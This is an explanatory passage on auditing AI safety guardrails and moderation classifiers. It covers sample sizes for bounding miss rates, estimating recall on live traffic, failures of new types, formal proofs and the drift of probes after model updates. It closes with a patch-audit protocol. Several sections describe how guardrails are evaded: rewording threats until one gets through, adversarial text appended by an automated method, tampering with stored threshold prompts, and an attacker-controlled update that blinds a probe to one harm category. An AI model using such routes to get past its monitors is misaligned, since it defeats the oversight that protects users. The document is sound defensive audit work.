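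A guardrail can score low on a hazard because its policy doesn't cover that hazard, or because it misses cases that the policy does cover. OpenAI's current moderation service caught only 0.1% of the harmful cases about code, but none of its categories covers insecure or biased code. A company that relies on the guardrail is unprotected either way, but a missing category calls for a new rule or another guardrail, while a patch may help if the policy already covers the hazard.

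Most of the errors were misses. On the social media cases, the guardrails averaged 70.1% precision and 47.9% recall.

Kang and colleagues also compared four generations of Meta's Llama Guard on Instagram's rules. Average F1 rose from 29.4 to 60.5, and F1 on misinformation rose from 4.5 to 69.2. F1 on hate speech reached 77.7 in the third generation but fell to 73.4 in the fourth. An audit that covers only the newly added hazards would not detect such a decline.

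### What a hazard list leaves out

A score for one category can hide a failing subgroup just as an overall score can. The AILuminate safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, uses 12 hazard categories. One of them, non-violent crimes, covers offences as different as fraud and drug dealing.

*HaloGuard 1.0* uses a list of 2,940 subcategories, while earlier open guardrails have roughly 9 to 14 categories. A language model asked to write examples for a broad category tends to repeat a few typical ones, and narrow subcategories force it to cover more cases. They also make it easier to trace a failure to a specific gap in the training data and to match the list to a company's rules.

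A finer list makes the boundaries between subcategories harder to draw consistently and leaves fewer examples in each. The guardrail's test set has 10,451 records, or fewer than four per subcategory on average.

Even 2,940 subcategories cover only what someone thought to include, and the schema completion used on chest X-rays has the same limit. The subcategories also divide harm mainly by topic, while some failures depend on form. For example, politeness can make a threat hard to detect, whatever the threat is about. *HaloGuard 1.0* therefore varies the style of request, the level of detail and the format within each subcategory. Three options for each would give 27 combinations per subcategory.

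In their benchmark, Kang and colleagues compared how guardrails performed on single messages and whole conversations, leaving out five guardrails with very low scores. Of the remaining 14, 12 had a higher F1 on conversations than on single messages about code, and 13 did for cybersecurity. An audit that uses only one format could therefore misjudge how well a guardrail handles the other.

### How many cases an audit needs

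Suppose a developer wants to show with 95% confidence that a guardrail misses less than 5% of threatening hate. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent cases is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. This bound is about 3/n, so the developer needs about 60 cases without a miss.

In OpenAI's sample of user prompts, 0.017% contained threatening hate. The last column of the table shows how many random messages someone would have to read, on average, to find enough cases at that rate.

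| Cases, all caught | Upper bound on miss rate | Random messages to read |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 24,000 |
| 20 | 14% | 118,000 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 353,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.8 million |

At 20 seconds per message, finding 60 cases would take almost 2,000 hours. The first row roughly matches the finer hazard list. Even if the guardrail caught all four cases in a subcategory, it could still be missing half of that kind of harm.

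Testing 60 cases in each of the 2,940 subcategories would take about 176,000 cases, some 17 times the size of the test set. Even if the guardrail missed 5% of cases in every subcategory, about 135 subcategories would show no misses by chance. An auditor who tests this many subcategories should retest the most dangerous ones before relying on a clean result.

A fairly good guardrail can also fail the 60-case test. With a true miss rate of 2%, it has only a 30% chance of catching all 60. To allow for one miss and still show a miss rate below 5%, the auditor needs about 93 cases. The auditor should set this number in advance, because adding cases after every disappointing result makes a false pass more likely.

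### Estimating what got through

To calculate recall on live traffic, the developer has to estimate how many harmful messages the guardrail missed. Suppose the guardrail flags 1,000 of a million messages, and reviewers judge 800 of these harmful. The reviewers also check a random sample of 5,000 of the 999,000 unflagged messages and find one that is harmful. Each message in this sample represents about 200 unflagged ones, so the best estimate is that the guardrail missed 200 harmful messages and its recall is 800/1,000, or 80%.

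This estimate depends on a single message. The 95% interval for the number of misses runs from about 5 to 1,100, so recall could be between 42% and 99%. Finding no harmful messages in the sample would have shown only that recall is probably above 57%. If the reviewers instead checked 50,000 messages and found ten harmful ones, the interval for recall would narrow to between 69% and 89%.

Reviewers' mistakes can easily distort the result. If they wrongly judge one harmless message in a thousand to be harmful, they will make about five such mistakes in the sample of 5,000, which would raise the estimated number of misses by about 1,000. Several people should therefore check every message that a reviewer marks as harmful. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that most of its guardrail's apparent misses on public benchmarks were labelling mistakes, although the guardrail's developers used their own policy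 to decide which labels were wrong.

Reviewers can find more harm by selecting messages with high scores, as OpenAI did with active learning. But this makes the estimate less reliable for messages with low scores. Suppose 9,000 of the unflagged messages score just below the threshold and the other 990,000 score much lower. The reviewers check 2,500 messages from each group:

| Unflagged messages | Checked | Harmful | Estimated misses | 95% upper bound |
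|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold, 9,000 | 2,500 | 40 | 144 | 186 |
| Much lower, 990,000 | 2,500 | 0 | 0 | 1,190 |

The auditor now has 40 missed messages to learn from instead of one, and a good estimate of the near misses. But the low-scoring group could still contain nearly 1,200 harmful messages. An audit needs both kinds of sample, and the auditor has to weight each group by its true size when combining them.

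### Failures of a new type

An auditor may also want to know how likely the next failure is to be of a type that nobody has seen. The Good-Turing estimate of this probability is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. If an auditor has sorted 200 failures into types, and 12 of those types contain only one failure, the next failure has about a 12/200, or 6%, chance of being a new type.

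To see why, we can hold out each of the 200 failures in turn and check whether its type appears among the other 199. It doesn't for those 12, so 6% of the failures would have been of a type new to someone who had seen the other 199.

The estimate depends heavily on how the auditor defines a type, so the auditor should define the types before counting. Sorting the same 200 failures into 12 broad categories might leave no category with only one failure, which would make the estimate zero, while sorting them by exact wording might make all 200 unique and the estimate 100%. The estimate also covers only failures that the same search would find. If reviewers look only at messages that users report, it excludes harms that users never report.

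### How adversaries break the assumptions

All these calculations assume that cases are independent, that they come from a stable source, and that their labels are correct. People who try to get past a guardrail break the first two assumptions. One person may send 60 versions of the same threat, which give little more information than one case. The auditor can reduce this problem by counting each sender or coordinated campaign once.

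Attackers also choose their messages. If a guardrail has an independent 5% chance of missing each threat, someone who tries 14 rewordings has about an even chance of getting at least one through. They can then reuse that wording, so the guardrail may soon miss far more than 5% of the threats people send. Attackers who look for new methods also raise the chance of a new type of failure above the Good-Turing estimate.

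To measure the effect of deliberate attacks, Kang and colleagues took harmful cases that five of the strongest guardrails had all flagged and used an automated method to add text designed to mislead the guardrails. One version of Granite Guardian then missed 92.8% of these cases on average, while WildGuard missed 19.8%.

### Test cases written for the audit

Random sampling finds so few cases that most audits also need cases written for the test. A language model can write 60 threats in minutes, but a bound of 5% then applies only to the kinds of threat the model writes.

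*HaloGuard 1.0* warns that prompts generated by a language model often look too clean, with uniform grammar and overly explicit requests, and tend to be longer than asked for. A guardrail could learn to recognise this style instead of the harm. To prevent this, the developers give the language model a real prompt whose style it should copy for both the harmful and the harmless version.

Languages with little training data cause further problems. One translation model refused to translate a harmful prompt into Swahili, and an early filter let the refusal into the data labeled as harmless. Another model repeated itself in more than 27% of its Yoruba output. For Amharic, manual review had found 30 translations of harmful prompts accurate, but a checking model rejected 29 of them. Auditors therefore need fluent speakers to check at least a sample of the translations.

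The choice of test cases can also make a guardrail look worse than it is on everyday traffic. For their finance and law tests, Kang and colleagues had a model rephrase harmful requests to appear to serve a good purpose. They built conversations only from requests that another language model, o4-mini, had answered instead of refusing, which probably removed some of the clearest harmful requests. The resulting test is useful for difficult cases, but a guardrail's recall on it is not an estimate of its recall in real use.

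Written test cases are more credible when they are based on real events. Some of the benchmark's examples about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, come from court cases, including ones in which the company had followed the law. An auditor could similarly base test threats on police reports or on messages shared by people who had received threats.

### What a formal proof covers

Testing can only cover cases that someone has collected. *Beyond Red-Teaming*, from May 2026, tries to prove that a classifier will flag a whole region of possible inputs. The researchers trained three classifiers based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, then drew a box around the embeddings of 10,000 toxic texts. Each classifier scores an embedding x as σ(w·x + b), where w contains the weights, b is a constant and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1.

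The lowest score in the box is always at one corner. That corner has the lower limit of each feature with a positive weight and the upper limit of each feature with a negative weight. If it scores above the threshold, the classifier will flag every embedding in the box, including those of texts nobody has tested.

Suppose the weights are 2 and −1, the constant is 0, the first feature ranges from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 2. The lowest total is 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0, which gives a score of 0.5. The proof succeeds at a threshold of 0.4 and fails at 0.6. But a failed proof doesn't show that the classifier misses any real text, because there may be no real text whose first feature is 1 and second is 2.

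The proof failed for all three classifiers, even when the researchers replaced the single box with several smaller ones. It failed partly because of empty corners and partly because some of the known toxic texts scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds. An ordinary test on the same texts would have found those misses.

The researchers also modelled the toxic embeddings as bell-shaped distributions and calculated the share of each that scored above the threshold: 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised its share to 100%, but its precision on a test of 200 texts fell from 93% to 63%.

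These percentages depend on how well the clouds fit the embeddings. Llama's threshold was the lowest score among 100 toxic test texts, so only about 1% of similar new texts should score below it. The missing 20% therefore probably reflects the clouds' poor fit more than actual misses.

The method checks only the last step of the classifier, and only near the embeddings of known harmful texts, so it does not certify the guardrail as a whole. Llama's box contained 23% of new toxic texts, so even a successful proof would have left out most of them. The method gives no guarantee for hazards without known examples. It also can't convert a failing point back into text, so the developer doesn't learn which messages to add to a patch.

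### Auditing again after an update

An audit can go out of date even if the developer doesn't change the guardrail. Some guardrails are probes, small classifiers that take as input the internal activity of the language model they protect. When that model is updated, the same prompt produces different activity, so the probe's input changes. Shire and Kim (2026) studied this in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, using 16 updates of public language models, two of which they tested on two datasets.

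They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts before the update, then left both unchanged. After the update, the false positive rate had at least doubled in 10 of the 18 tests and fallen by more than half in one. The table shows the largest rise and the one large fall.

| Measure | Largest rise, before | After | Large fall, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 1.01% | 15.12% | about 1% | about 0.05% |
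| Recall | 39.6% | 79.1% | 73.8% | 36.5% |
| AUC | 0.917 | 0.911 | 0.978 | 0.973 |

In the second case, the probe's recall fell by half. A developer who looked only at AUC would have missed both problems, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. If harmless scores follow a bell curve and the threshold flags 1% of them, raising every score by one standard deviation increases the false positive rate to 9% without changing the AUC.

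Shire and Kim propose a simple check that needs no new labels. The developer stores a set of harmless prompts, scores them with the new model, and uses the mean and standard deviation of the scores to estimate how many would now exceed the threshold. Across all the layers they examined in the first group of updates, this check detected 91.8% of the cases in which the false positive rate had doubled or halved, while a check based on AUC detected 1.9% of them. The proposed check also correctly cleared 89.8% of the remaining cases.

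Setting a new threshold on the stored prompts brought the false positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. But this gives attackers a reason to tamper with the stored prompts. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the threshold lies near the tenth-highest score, so replacing ten prompts with harmful ones that score very high can raise it sharply. In the experiments, the probe then flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

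A correct overall false positive rate also doesn't show that the probe still catches each kind of harm. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls the model update and wants the probe to miss one category of harm. The attack succeeded for one of three target categories, in three of five attempts, and neither the AUC check nor the check on harmless prompts detected it. Testing the probe on 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category did detect it. Shire and Kim added this test only after seeing the attack's results, and the attacker had not tried to evade it.

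A guardrail that reads only text will give the same text the same score after the protected model changes. But the new model may write different answers, and people may use it for different things, so the developer still needs to check a new sample. When the guardrail itself changes, its categories may change too, which is why Shire and Kim excluded updates of Llama Guard from their main comparison. A developer comparing two versions of a guardrail should apply the same written definitions of harm to both.

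### An audit protocol for patches

A patch needs a test set that its developers never see. Otherwise, they may choose the version that happens to do best on it. A guardrail with a true miss rate of 5% has about a 5% chance of catching 60 cases in a row. If a developer tries 20 such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one catches all 60 is about 61%.

Before the patch:

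1. Write down which messages count as the failure, which are related and which are harmless. Set the highest acceptable miss rate and false positive rate.
2. Sort the known failures into types, and use the types seen only once to estimate how often new ones will appear.
3. Collect cases from real traffic, several human writers and at least one language model. Include harmless messages that resemble the harmful ones.
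4. Keep each original message together with its paraphrases, translations and harmless counterparts. Assign these groups at random to training, development or the sealed set.
5. Give the sealed set to someone outside the patch team. It should contain at least 60 independent harmful cases for a 5% limit, or 93 if the rules allow one miss.
6. Store harmless prompts for setting the threshold and small labelled sets for the other hazards. Limit who can change them, and record the current guardrail's results.

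After the patch:

7. Use only the development set to choose between versions. Set the threshold of the chosen version on stored harmless prompts so that its false positive rate matches the old one.
8. Run the old and new versions once on the sealed set. Report the misses and their upper bound for each hazard, and run the neighbourhood test on held-out cases.
9. Test the other hazards and a large sample of ordinary messages. Investigate any category that has become worse, even if the average has improved.
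10. Ask people who did not write the patch examples to attack both versions, and record how many attempts they need for each success.
11. Release the new version to a small share of traffic first. Label random unflagged messages as well as those just below the threshold, and estimate recall with an interval.
12. After opening the sealed set, use it only for routine checks or training, and write a new one before the next patch.
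13. Repeat the audit when the guardrail, the model it protects, the hazard list or the traffic changes. If attackers find a new method, test it immediately.
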